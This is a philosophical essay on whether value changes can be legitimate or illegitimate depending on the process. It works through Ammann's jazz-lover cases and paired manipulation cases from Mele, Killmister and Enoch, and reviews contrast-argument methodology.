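# Legitimate and illegitimate value change: what paired examples show, and whether most people accept the distinction

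## The claim, and the two jazz lovers offered as proof

Value change is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake. Someone who was indifferent to the suffering of animals and comes to care about it has changed her values, while someone who switches from the bus to the train because the train is faster has only changed her mind about means. Some philosophers hold that the process by which a value changes can be acceptable or objectionable, regardless of which value results. A value change is legitimate, in this sense, if the process was acceptable.

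Writers usually support the claim with a pair of stories. Two people arrive at the same new value, one by a process that seems fine and the other by a process that seems wrong, and the author invites the reader to notice the difference. The reader responds with an intuition, a verdict on a case that seems right before anyone has argued for it. Philosophers of autonomy have long told stories about manipulated people for a similar purpose. In 2023, the researcher Nora Ammann offered a compact pair of such stories in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on values and the design of AI systems.

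### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Daniel does not care for jazz. (Ammann's text calls him David in its first lines and then Daniel.) He recently went to a concert with a friend who loves jazz, and he was so bored that he secretly slept through parts of it. Still, he has an inkling that jazz is deeply valuable in a way he has not yet grasped. So he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention, but slowly the music begins to sound different, and in the end he appreciates it as deeply as his friend does.

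Ammann takes the model for Daniel from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who wants to know how people get themselves to care about things they do not yet care about. In the interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard also uses a musical example, asking why anyone should take a music appreciation class. The value of classical music would be a good reason, but the person who needs the class presumably does not see that value yet. She answers that people can act on reasons that rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of some good. She calls these proleptic reasons, and Daniel's inkling is one of them.

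Elsa also starts out with no appreciation of jazz and comes to love it. She has joined a cult that venerates the love of jazz as a central part of its ideology. The cult gets all its members to love jazz through coercive persuasion, which relies on pressure and other means that weaken a person's ability to resist. It uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances.

The comparison works only if Elsa's love of jazz is real. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, sets aside cases of "pretend" change, such as a person at gunpoint who acts against values she still holds. If Elsa only pretended to enjoy jazz, hers would be such a case. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, gives a fuller test, adapted from an account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. To value a thing is to believe that it is good, to be emotionally sensitive to it, to see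 it as giving one reasons to act, and to experience all of this as warranted. Elsa has to meet all four conditions by the end, which means that she, like Daniel, must think her love of jazz is warranted.

The other jazz lover, Finley, had no particular attitude to jazz until a content recommender system began suggesting videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Ammann leaves this case undecided because it has some features of both legitimate and illegitimate value change. Finley was not following an earlier inkling that jazz might be worthwhile, and took in the videos passively. The company's economic interests shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's experience did, and such platforms can exploit human psychology in ways that make their use compulsive. But nothing that happened to Finley was nearly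 as bad as what the cult did to Elsa. How to judge cases like Finley's is a question for later.

### The argument from the two cases

Ammann's workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, compresses her project into three claims. Human values are malleable and not fixed; some cases of value change are legitimate and others are illegitimate; and AI systems have a growing capacity to affect how people's values change. She concludes that work on AI must make sure the systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor forestall legitimate ones. Daniel and Elsa are there to support the middle claim. Step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

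1. People's values can genuinely change.
2. Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz, by very different processes.
3. Most people would agree that Daniel's change is largely unproblematic, that Elsa's is largely problematic, and that the difference between them matters morally.
4. The difference cannot lie in the love of jazz, since both of them end up with it, so it lies in the process.
5. When most people share a verdict on a clear case, that is good evidence that the verdict is right.
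6. Therefore some value changes are legitimate and others are illegitimate, and the new value alone does not settle which are which.

Ammann never states the fifth premise, but she needs something like it to get from what people think to a conclusion about what is acceptable. The fourth premise is also more open to dispute than it looks, because a cult differs from a few weeks of concerts in many ways at once.

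Ammann describes the two cases as an existence proof of sorts, for which one clear example each of legitimate and illegitimate value change is enough. She does not claim that every value change is one or the other, and she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that there may be grey areas, so Finley is not a counterexample. But someone could accept the whole argument and still not know what to think about a religious upbringing or an advertising campaign.

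### Whether values change at all

Some readers will object to the first premise. They think a person's ultimate values stay fixed, and that what looks like a change of values is a change in how she pursues them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* draws the distinction they rely on, using the example of a person who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. That wish is instrumental, because it depends entirely on the expected cure, while the wish to save the sister's life is terminal.

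Ammann illustrates the objection with a yellow box. Suppose she likes chocolates and believes there are some in the box, so she wants it nearby. When she learns that it is empty, she loses interest in it. Her values have changed in a sense, but she likes chocolates as much as before. Similarly, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds, but perhaps he has always wanted pleasure and has only discovered that poetry is a good way to get it. The same could be true of Daniel.

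In reply, she accepts that people have fundamental values if "fundamental" just means least likely to change. The wish not to be hungry is surely harder to change than a taste for a particular food. The objection works only if fundamental values are fixed and everything else is a strategy for satisfying them. She rejects this stronger view because one can always invent a higher value to explain away a change in a lower one. For example, wanting the box is explained by wanting chocolates, wanting chocolates by wanting tasty food, and wanting tasty food by wanting pleasure. She thinks a theory that can account for any change in this way explains nothing. Knowing that Garry seeks "pleasure" also doesn't help us predict whether he will take to jazz. And his friend Harriet would give him far less reason to try poetry if she described it only as an effective strategy for seeking pleasure.

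These replies show that the theory of fixed values is uninformative, but not that it is false. Ammann argues against it more directly elsewhere in the essay. People have limited minds, and they come to care about things in situations they had never conceived of. For all such values to have been present from the start, a person would need to have carried around a representation of everything she would ever come to value, which is hard to believe. Ammann makes a similar point about children. A child who hates violence might grow into a pacifist, or might come to think that only a strong state keeps the peace. If both paths are open, the child did not already have the adult's values, and the child's development involves a genuine change by Ammann's definition.

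The definition of an instrumental value also suggests a test. Once the chocolates are gone, the yellow box is of no interest. If Daniel valued jazz only for the pleasure it gives him, he should be just as willing to give it up for any other source of equal pleasure, and he should feel that he had lost nothing. Perhaps he would, but most people who love a kind of music do not seem to be like that. Callard draws the same distinction with two changes in her own life. When she gave up vegetarianism to be a good guest among her Hungarian relatives, she was serving a value she already had, hospitality, and she could see beforehand what the change was for. When she began graduate study in classics, she could not see this, because she was still trying to grasp the value of classics. She calls the first change self-cultivation and the second aspiration. In her terms, the objection is that all aspiration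 is really self-cultivation.

A different version of the objection concedes that ultimate values drift but holds that they shouldn't. If I value something for its own sake, I seem to have no reason to want to stop. Ammann notes that expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, lends this view some support because it treats any change in genuine values as undesirable or as a failure of rationality. This version challenges the verdict on Daniel more than the premise that values change. If his love of jazz is a new ultimate value, then something has gone wrong with him too, which seems hard to believe when he just went to some concerts.

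Even if the objector is right about the first version and Daniel has only learned what gives him pleasure, he learned it by listening, while Elsa was influenced by a cult and its drugs. A reader can still ask whether that is an acceptable way to bring somebody to a new enthusiasm.

### Why the process, and which process

Ammann avoids asking whether the new value is a good one, because a change of values also changes the standard by which one would judge the result. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, illustrates the difficulty with his own deliberations about adopting a child. Before the adoption he might value remaining child-free above being a parent, and afterwards he might rank them the other way round. Each self will approve of its own ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* credits Edna Ullmann-Margalit with the idea that big decisions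 escape rational assessment because they tend to transform the person who makes them. Asking how the change came about seems to avoid this problem, and Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy for this reason. If a government wins a fair election and then governs badly, the election was still fair.

The problem is worse in some other cases than in Ammann's own examples. She distinguishes replacing a value, as when someone drops her old view of animals and stops eating meat, from adding a value while keeping the others. Daniel adds a value. He still cares about nearly everything he cared about before, so he has plenty of unchanged values by which to judge whether jazz is taking up too much of his time. The standard for judging processes is also something a person values, so it can change too. In the Minds Almost Meeting podcast *Can We Change Values?*, Callard points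 out to the economist Robin Hanson that a person who criticises one of her values relies on another that she is not questioning. Elsa may come out of the cult thinking that its methods are splendid. To say that she is wrong, one must hold some view about good and bad processes fixed, and argue for it.

Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on self-determination, meaning how far the person determined the process herself and how far she could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel acted of his own accord and could have quit after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology so that she could no longer change course. A person might also freely enter a treatment that nobody can halt halfway, and the criterion doesn't specify how to weigh her free choice against her inability to stop.

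She offers all this as a starting point and says that self-determination alone does not fully explain legitimacy. She wants to test it against parenting and education, which look like hard cases because small children choose very little of what shapes them. She also accepts the awkward consequence that her criterion would forbid pressing a button to make everyone in the world peaceful, unless the people affected had some way to back out.

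Ammann's reliance on Callard is also a problem, because Ammann wants a notion of legitimacy that applies whatever the result. Callard says she assumes throughout that the changes she discusses are for the better, and that her central distinction makes sense only for such changes. If Daniel's story is attractive partly because he was right about jazz, then using Callard's model has introduced a judgment about the result that the argument was supposed to do without.

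### What most people would be agreeing to

Ammann reports no survey. She expects people to agree widely about her examples, and she "would argue most people would agree" that Daniel and Elsa differ. These predictions are plausible, but "most people accept the distinction" could mean at least three things.

The claim could mean that most people would say Daniel's change is fine and Elsa's is not. This is the least demanding reading, and I doubt many people would dispute it.

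If the claim means that people judge the two cases differently because of the process, it doesn't follow from the fact that they judge them differently. A reader might disapprove of what happened to Elsa because psychoactive drugs are dangerous, or because cults take people's money, without considering how she acquired her taste in music.

It could also mean that most people would endorse the general principle that a change of values can be objectionable because of how it came about, whatever the new value is. Someone might respond to the process in the jazz stories but reject the principle after hearing about a violent bigot who was tricked into kindness. It is also possible to endorse the principle and see nothing wrong in Elsa's case, because one thinks loving jazz is harmless.

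Ammann's third premise is that Daniel and Elsa get different verdicts and that the difference matters morally. Her fourth is that the process of value change explains those verdicts, and a poll about the two cases would be least informative about this premise. The argument doesn't require ordinary people to endorse the general principle, since Ammann draws it from the cases herself. But saying that most people accept the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value change will sound like a claim that they endorse the principle.

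## Choosing a pair of cases

An argument from paired cases can fail if the two stories differ in some way their writer overlooked, because readers may then judge them differently for reasons unrelated to how anyone came to hold a value. Philosophers have written many such pairs, but mostly to settle other questions, such as who deserves blame or whether someone is living her own life, and few of them can be used here unchanged.

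### What a usable pair needs

Both people should end with the same value and hold it in the same way. If one loves jazz and the other merely puts up with it, a reader can attribute the different verdicts to the results. The value should also be new to both, so a woman who has loved jazz since she was six is a poor match for a man who took it up last month.

The value that changes should be one that few people praise or condemn. Readers who are horrified by a value will probably find fault with whatever produced it, and readers who admire it will tend to overlook faults in the process. A love of jazz is a good choice. But the value should also matter enough that someone could mind gaining or losing it. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, describes a hypnotist who implants a desire for a slice of cheesecake. That desire is uncontroversial, but it is passing, and so hardly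 a change in what a person cares about.

The process has to be believable, which is hard to achieve when the story involves brain surgery. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) points out that implanting a single desire might achieve little, because it is unclear why a person would act on it if nothing else in her inclined her to see a point in doing so. If the desire were strong enough to move her anyway, it would be more like an urge. Talbert borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off, although he had no interest in music or news and didn't mind silence. A scientist who got a man to play jazz records in that way would not have given him a love of jazz, because the man would also have to find something in the music that appealed to him.

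The wording of a case should not give away whether the value change was legitimate. "Brainwashed" is openly a judgment. "Coerced" and "manipulated" seem more descriptive, but Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, doubts that anyone can define coercion in nonmoral terms, and he is even less hopeful about manipulation. If he is right, saying that a cult coerced Elsa already implies that the cult did something wrong. It would be better to describe what the members did, such as keeping her awake for three nights and putting a drug in her tea. Readers may well disapprove of those acts, but they would be making that judgment themselves.

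These requirements are difficult to meet all at once. An author who wants a clearly objectionable process and a harmless result usually resorts to fictional neuroscience, which makes the story hard to believe. A realistic process, such as cult indoctrination, tends to cause other harms.

### Values built over a life or implanted overnight

In a 1995 book, Alfred Mele describes Ann and Beth, two philosophers at the same university. Ann works very long hours and has few outside interests, while Beth values a rounded life and limits the time she gives to philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has a team secretly alter Beth's brain, and afterwards her values match Ann's. When Beth reflects on a life of philosophy, she wholeheartedly approves of it. Mele concludes that Ann developed her values autonomously, but that Beth did not and only appears to govern herself.

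Mele stipulates that the two women are alike in every relevant psychological feature, so their present values cannot explain a difference in the verdicts. It also helps that few people have strong feelings about devotion to philosophy. But the women are matched only in how they end up. Ann built up her values over many years, and nothing suggests that she gave up a rounded life to do it. Beth had such a life and lost it, and a reader might feel sorry for her for that reason alone.

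Mele's commentary also breaks the rule about wording. In the passage Talbert quotes, "the dean and his cronies seized control" of the direction of Beth's life, and external governors "lurk" behind a facade. Anyone presenting the case to ordinary readers could cut these phrases, but the secrecy and the dean's interest in a more productive department are part of the plot.

More recently, Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, says he prefers examples in which someone who worked hard to shape her own character wakes up with the opposite values. De Marco and Cyr reproduce such a pair in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly, so he freely set out to get rid of his reservations, and succeeded. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists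 came in the night, erased the values that competed with Chuck's, and implanted his. They left her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. But the desire fits her new values and she sees no good reason to resist it, so she kills him that afternoon.

Many people will judge that Chuck is responsible for his killings and that Sally is not, and Mele agrees with them. The pair varies exactly what Mele wants to vary, since Chuck changed his values through years of effort and Sally's were changed in a single night. But the pair is nearly useless for testing whether a change of values was acceptable. People can object to turning a kind woman into a murderer without any theory about processes. Chuck also fails as the acceptable case. He chose and directed his own change of values, so he meets Ammann's standard of self-determination about as well as Daniel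 does, yet hardly anyone would say that what he did to himself was fine.

Mele also reverses the story, so that the psychologists make Chuck as kind as Sally and he goes on to do charitable deeds. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to deny him any credit. This helps to show that horror at the killings doesn't fully explain people's judgments about the original story, but people are still judging credit for the deeds rather than the change that led to them.

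### Two women and a remark at breakfast

Killmister compares two young women, Julie and Meredith, who have each recently entered a relationship with a much older man. Each woman's partner remarks that he would find her more attractive if she had larger breasts. After thinking it over, Julie decides to leave him, while Meredith decides to have implants. Killmister assumes that most people would regard Julie's decision as autonomous and would have at least some doubts about Meredith's.

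An argument about process needs two cases that differ in process but end in the same decision. In this pair, everything up to the decision is the same and only the decision differs, so a reader who dislikes cosmetic surgery could judge the two women differently for that reason alone. It is also unclear whether either woman's values have changed. Meredith may have cared about pleasing her partners all along.

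Killmister instead deliberately leaves out details to see what more we would need to know about Meredith, and she warns that intuitions about such cases may mislead us. She thinks autonomy comes in degrees along five dimensions. We would need to know how well Meredith understands the operation, how well she knows her own motives, and whether she would still endorse those motives if she knew their origin and the relevant facts. We would also need to know whether her intention reflects her motives and whether the surgery carries out her intention. Only the question about endorsement concerns the origin of her values.

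An author could rebuild the pair by giving both women the same wish for implants and varying how each came to have it. But people have strong opinions about cosmetic surgery, so it would be hard to tell whether readers were reacting to the surgery or to how the wish arose.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds that he cannot reach them, and stops wanting them, perhaps because he has persuaded himself that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fable famous among philosophers and called the fox's change an "adaptive preference". According to Enoch, Elster used this term only for changes that happen unconsciously. Elster called the deliberate shaping of one's own desires "character planning" and thought it was more compatible with autonomy.

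This contrast seems likely to give a better pair than Mele's or Killmister's. Two people can give up the same unattainable wish, one without noticing and the other on purpose. Nobody condemns the result, and both processes are familiar from ordinary life. The fox himself is a poor example, however, because if he now believes that the grapes are sour, he has changed a belief and may like sweet grapes as much as ever. Enoch recognizes that this change of belief is unusual, since being unable to reach grapes is no evidence about how they taste.

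Enoch's other example is a teenager who would most like to compose great music, discovers that she isn't talented enough, and becomes a decent philosopher. If she has always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, her preferences haven't changed when she chooses philosophy over law. If she turns against composing because she finds out that composers have miserable personal lives, she has only learned more about what that career would involve. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to a musical career she could have had.

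Suppose two teenagers reach this point. One drifts there because it hurts to keep wanting something out of reach. The other decides to stop minding, avoids concerts for a year and reads a lot of Plato. Readers might slightly prefer the deliberate route, but it is hard to see what they could object to in the drift. Enoch thinks Elster's contrast oversimplifies, because causes we are unaware of shape many, perhaps all, of our preferences. He does find something irrational in adaptive preferences. The teenager drops music because wanting it is painful, not because of anything about music or philosophy. This is like trying to believe that the number of stars is even because a rich man has offered money for believing it. But Enoch denies that this irrationality makes the preference any less her own.

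Enoch argues that a preference is less one's own when injustice has shaped it. He describes a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and who endorses this wholeheartedly. In his view, her preference is not fully autonomous because a social order that violates her rights has shaped it. He compares her with a woman who makes the same sacrifice out of love, in a place where nobody expects it of wives. He doesn't recommend her choice, but he sees no failure of autonomy in it. Likewise, he thinks the fox's change of heart involves no loss of autonomy if the grapes are simply out of reach, but it does if the fox was entitled to the grapes and could have had them, and Aesop took them away because he needed the story.

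The two foxes are a very close match, and a human version would not be hard to write. One teenager gives up music because she lacks talent, and another because a rival forged a rejection letter from the conservatoire. Both come to prefer philosophy. But a terrible event in the background is not enough to make a change of values illegitimate. Enoch gives the example of a kidnapper who locks someone in a room for years with little but a piano. The victim comes to love playing it and still does after her release. She would not love the piano without the kidnapping, yet Enoch thinks her love of it is no less her own, because the injustice was incidental to it. He admits that he cannot say exactly which causal routes count. The forged letter could turn out to be like the kidnapping, a wrong that happened to leave the girl in circumstances where she changed. The cult, by contrast, set out to make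 Elsa love jazz and worked on that directly.

| Pair | The same in both | Different | What the author concludes | Difficulty for a test of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Beth (Mele) | Wholehearted devotion to philosophy | Years of development, or secret brain alteration | Ann is autonomous and Beth is not | Only Beth loses a rounded life |
| Chuck and Sally (Mele) | A killer's values | Years of deliberate effort, or one night | Chuck is responsible and Sally is not | Everyone condemns the result |
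| Julie and Meredith (Killmister) | The partner's remark | Leaving him, or having surgery | Autonomy comes in degrees | The results differ |
| The fox and the character planner (Elster) | Giving up an unattainable wish | Unconscious or deliberate change | Planning is friendlier to autonomy | The fox may only have changed his beliefs |
| Two hungry wives (Enoch) | Going without food for a husband's sake | Oppressive norms, or love alone | Only the oppressed wife lacks autonomy here | Few people are neutral about the result |
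| Two foxes (Enoch) | No longer wanting the grapes | Bad luck, or theft | Only the theft undermines autonomy | Readers may object to the theft and ignore the change |

### Whether the origin of a value matters

Mele's cases belong to a dispute about moral responsibility. On the historical view, whether a value is truly one's own depends partly on how one came to have it. Mele holds a version of this view about responsibility for actions. On his account, two people could be in exactly the same internal condition and do the same thing, yet only one might be responsible, because of how each got into that condition. Harry Frankfurt, his best-known opponent, denied this. Frankfurt held that if someone acts on a desire he wholeheartedly endorses, and the desire fits with the rest of his mind, how he got that way makes no difference to his responsibility.

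Mele's only historical condition on responsibility is that a person lack a certain kind of history. To show why he doesn't require a history of some particular kind, he imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs and values already in place and the power to shed any value she likes. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does. Sally has the kind of history that Mele's condition excludes. Her old values left no room even for a desire to kill, and she was responsible for having those values. Then manipulators suddenly transformed them without her consent, so that killing became attractive. After that, either she could not bring herself to refrain, or she could refrain only because of other values that the manipulators had supplied. Mele says that a person is not responsible for the act when all of this is true of her.

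Mele's 1995 condition was broader. It counted a value as compelled if the person acquired it by a route that bypassed her powers of reflection, had not arranged this herself, could neither shed the value nor weaken it much over the period in question, and had no other, uncompelled values that would support it. Killmister objects that this describes a good deal of ordinary upbringing. Parents teach a child to respect evidence before she can weigh any, and when she later approves of this respect, she is relying on it. Suppose that Julie's parents also taught her early that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. If she leaves her partner for that reason, Mele's condition implies that she isn't acting autonomously, which seems wrong.

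Talbert entirely rejects the historical view of blame. Like the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he thinks blame is a response to the ill will or indifference people show one another. Suppose that Beth, full of her new zeal, deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. Beth has weighed Ann's interests against her own ambition and decided that Ann's interests hardly count, and Ann resents this. If we tell Ann not to blame Beth, we are asking her to treat the injury as if a wild animal had mauled her.

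Talbert also asks when Beth would become responsible again if the manipulation excused her. Ten years later, it would be odd to say that nothing she had done since deserved praise or blame. But it is hard to say what could have changed, since she had all the abilities of an adult on the first morning. Talbert does allow that some manipulation excuses people. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, the captors get soldiers to do things without involving the soldiers' values, so the soldiers' actions don't reveal what they care about. Beth's actions do, because she acts on her values in the usual way. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* offers a compromise, using the story of Billy, a good father who receives selfish values overnight and considers leaving three small children alone while he plays golf. On this view, the reversal may lessen his blame but doesn't remove it.

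Even if Talbert is right about all this, the dean may still have done something wrong. Talbert himself finds the manipulation offensive because the dean apparently decided that the gains he hoped for outweighed any objections Beth might have had. Beth can be the victim of that manipulation and still be fully responsible for what she later does to Ann. Whether a change of values was legitimate depends on how the change was brought about, not on whether the person is responsible for what she does afterward.

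One of Mele's examples makes the same separation with a much more benign result. Phil is a generous man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite view overnight, and in the morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele thinks it would be hard to get most readers to say that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed. Those readers could still be appalled at the surgeons. This fits well with a suggestion by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, which De Marco and Cyr report, that our intuitions about manipulated people are really about their autonomy, which they could lack while still being responsible for what they do.

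Some of Talbert's argument does bear on legitimacy, though. He says that if a stroke had changed Beth in the same way, nobody would regard her new condition as the result of a moral infringement. That seems right. If a stroke turned a man who was indifferent to music into a lover of jazz, nobody would have wronged him either, yet he would have had even less control over the change than Elsa had. His change is illegitimate if the word means that he had no control over the process, but not if it means that somebody did wrong. A writer who relies on a manipulated character never has to choose between these meanings, because the character has both been wronged and lost control.

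Talbert also challenges Mele's treatment of Chuck. Chuck chose to become a wholehearted killer, but only someone to whom that life already appealed would have chosen it, and he did not choose to find it appealing. If Beth's lack of control over where her values came from excuses her, then Chuck's should excuse him. Daniel likewise did not choose his inkling that jazz was worth his time. This would be a serious problem for a theory that required a legitimate change to be one's own doing all the way back to its origins. Ammann's criterion is weaker, and Daniel meets it because he could have stayed at home, whatever the source of his inkling.

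### Bypassing, and a case where nothing goes in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes that philosophers widely agree that brainwashing threatens autonomy but disagree about how. One popular answer is that brainwashers bypass a person's own capacities. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, these are the capacities for critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. The psychologists who worked on Sally in her sleep bypassed all of them.

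The main rival view is that Sally's relation to her manipulators is what matters. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that counts against it. Natalie is as sweet as Sally was, until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values overnight, and she too kills a neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, the reason can't be that somebody manipulated her. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses a similar story about a man called Plum, who gets his character and values from radio signals that a machine sends out at random as he grows up. Nobody designed the machine or controls it.

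Bypassing seems a promising account of legitimacy too. Daniel used his attention and judgment throughout those weeks of concerts, whereas the cult used drugs to bypass Elsa's. The account has known gaps when applied to responsibility. De Marco and Cyr mention Ernie, whom a goddess creates as a zygote because she knows he will perform a certain act thirty years later. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible for the act, even though his capacities develop normally and nobody bypasses them.

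A different difficulty arises when the manipulators only remove a value. Suppose Matt has loved both jazz and rock climbing since he was a student, and has always chosen climbing when he had a free weekend. One night, without his knowledge, manipulators remove his love of climbing and change nothing else. Matt now spends his weekends in jazz clubs and is perfectly happy there.

What happened to Matt seems objectionable, but he did not acquire any value by a route that bypassed his capacities. He came to love jazz years ago by listening to it, and the manipulators did not change that love. Mele's condition from 1995 concerns how a person comes to have a value, so it gives no reason to object to any value that Matt now holds. The later condition doesn't apply to him either, because his old values never ruled out a weekend of jazz. Mele offers the later condition only as one way of losing responsibility,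 so Matt is not a counterexample to it, but it doesn't help explain what is wrong with the change.

A defender of the bypassing account can answer that the list of capacities includes sustaining one's values, and that the manipulators bypassed this capacity because they gave Matt no chance to hold on to climbing. This is a good reply, but the account must then cover how people lose values as well as how they get them, and people often lose values without exercising any capacity. Matt's friend Rob also loved climbing, and over ten years he gradually stopped caring about it. He never assessed or endorsed the change, and one spring he noticed that he hadn't missed climbing. If bypassing is what makes a loss objectionable, the defender needs to explain why Rob's capacities were not bypassed too. Perhaps the difference is that Rob could have noticed his interest fading and done something about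 it, but then much of the explanation comes from his chance to intervene, which is close to what Ammann means by self-determination.

Matt and Rob also make a better pair than most of those in the table. They end with the same priorities, nobody objects to jazz, and both have lost climbing, so a reader can't pity one for a loss the other was spared. Removing a value also avoids Talbert's worry about how a single implanted desire could take hold in a mind with no use for it, although the overnight removal is still science fiction.

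## Finding which difference drives the verdict

Ammann thinks the key difference between Daniel and Elsa is self-determination. But their stories differ in at least seven other ways, any of which might explain why a reader disapproves of Elsa's.

| Feature | Daniel | Elsa |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent with a purpose | His friend loves jazz but has no plans for him | The cult wants every member to love jazz |
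| Pressure | None | Coercive persuasion |
| Drugs | None | Psychoactive substances |
| Deception | None | Not in the story, but easy to assume |
| Group membership | He carries on with his usual life | She joins a group with an ideology |
| Prior wish to change | An inkling that jazz is worth the effort | None in the story |
| Likely harm | A few dull evenings | Not in the story, but easy to assume |

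Many readers will probably assume that the cult lied to Elsa and harmed her, because cults in the news tend to do both. If one reader pictures a woman who has lost her savings and no longer speaks to her parents, and another pictures someone who took mushrooms at concerts she enjoyed, they are judging different cases.

Self-determination also overlaps with the rest of the list. Pressure makes it harder to leave, and a person who doesn't know about a plan can't decide to stop it. Ammann could therefore say that these features matter because they reduce self-determination. Testing this requires a case that has one of these features but leaves the person in charge.

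### Changing one feature at a time

One can write such cases by starting from Daniel's story and adding a single feature of Elsa's. If the new story still seems fine, that feature isn't enough by itself to make a change of values illegitimate. One can also start from Elsa's story and remove a feature or add one that only Daniel's has. If the story still seems bad, that alteration isn't enough to make the change legitimate. In each of the following four cases, the person ends up loving jazz as deeply as Daniel and Elsa do.

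1. Daniel takes a drug. A doctor tells him about a harmless pill that makes it easier to concentrate on music. He reads up on it, takes it before concerts for six weeks, and could stop on any evening. When he gives up the pill, he finds that he still loves jazz.
2. Daniel's friend has a plan. She would like company at concerts, so she tells him that she means to win him over and has chosen some records and concerts for the purpose. He says she is welcome to try.
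3. Daniel's friend has a secret plan. She chooses the same records and concerts, but lets him think that she is just playing whatever she likes.
4. Elsa asks for it. She has always wanted to love jazz. She reads a full account of what the cult does to its members, including the drugs, and joins for that reason. The rest of her story stays the same.

The first case includes a drug but leaves Daniel as much in charge as before. If readers accept this case but object to the drugs in Elsa's story, their objection is probably to how the cult used them. If readers object to Daniel's case, self-determination can't be the whole explanation.

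The secret plan should be compared with the open plan, because it adds both concealment and a person with a purpose to Daniel's original story. Pressure raises the same difficulty, since somebody has to apply it. Secrecy also takes away a little of Daniel's self-determination. He can stop listening to the records, but he can't call off a plan he has never heard of, and no rewriting of the story would change that.

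In the fourth case, Elsa has both a prior wish to love jazz and full information about the cult, so we can't tell which one drives the verdict. To separate them, we would need another case in which she wants to love jazz but doesn't know what the cult will do to her.

### The two drownings

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a contrast argument. The best-known example comes from medical ethics. In 1973, the American Medical Association adopted a statement that let patients and their families decide to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent, but condemned mercy killing. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked one idea behind the policy's appeal, that killing someone is in itself worse than letting someone die. He wanted two cases that were exactly alike except that in one a person kills someone and in the other a person lets someone die.

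Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the boy in the bath, and makes it look like an accident. Jones also stands to inherit and also sneaks in to drown his cousin. But as he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, and the boy drowns without Jones touching him.

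Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith. He concludes that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally, and that this holds for doctors too. In his view, many people disagree because most of the killings they hear about are murders committed from bad motives, while most of the cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors acting humanely. They therefore think killing is worse in itself, when the difference comes from the motives.

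Daniel's and Elsa's cases differ in far more than the single respect that Rachels's standard allows, and even his own pair may not meet that standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith did not have the option of letting him die. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

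Readers can also miss a moral difference within a pair. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, a survey of this debate, quotes Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines that taste the same once green persimmon juice is added to both. In the survey, the juice stands for both men's willingness to kill a child for money. If Elsa's cult also starved its members, readers might be too appalled to care whether it had lied to them.

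A different question may bring out the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill Smith or Jones if that would bring the child back to life, and she thinks it would be for Smith but not for Jones. Similarly, if two value changes seem equally bad, one could ask whether whoever caused each one would have to pay for a treatment to reverse it.

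Warren Quinn objected that the usual claim about killing concerns how hard it is to justify, and two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. In his example, the police need less reason than your neighbour does to enter your home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Concealment could similarly make an act harder to justify without necessarily making it worse when it is unjustified. Suppose only a love of music will get Daniel out of a deep depression. That might be reason enough for his friend to carry out her plan openly, but it is less clear that it would justify deceiving him.

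### When features combine

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected to the form of the contrast argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument assumes that if a feature matters morally, any two cases that differ only in that feature will differ morally. Kagan traces this assumption to the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. He asks why we should add these contributions rather than multiply them or combine them in some other way.

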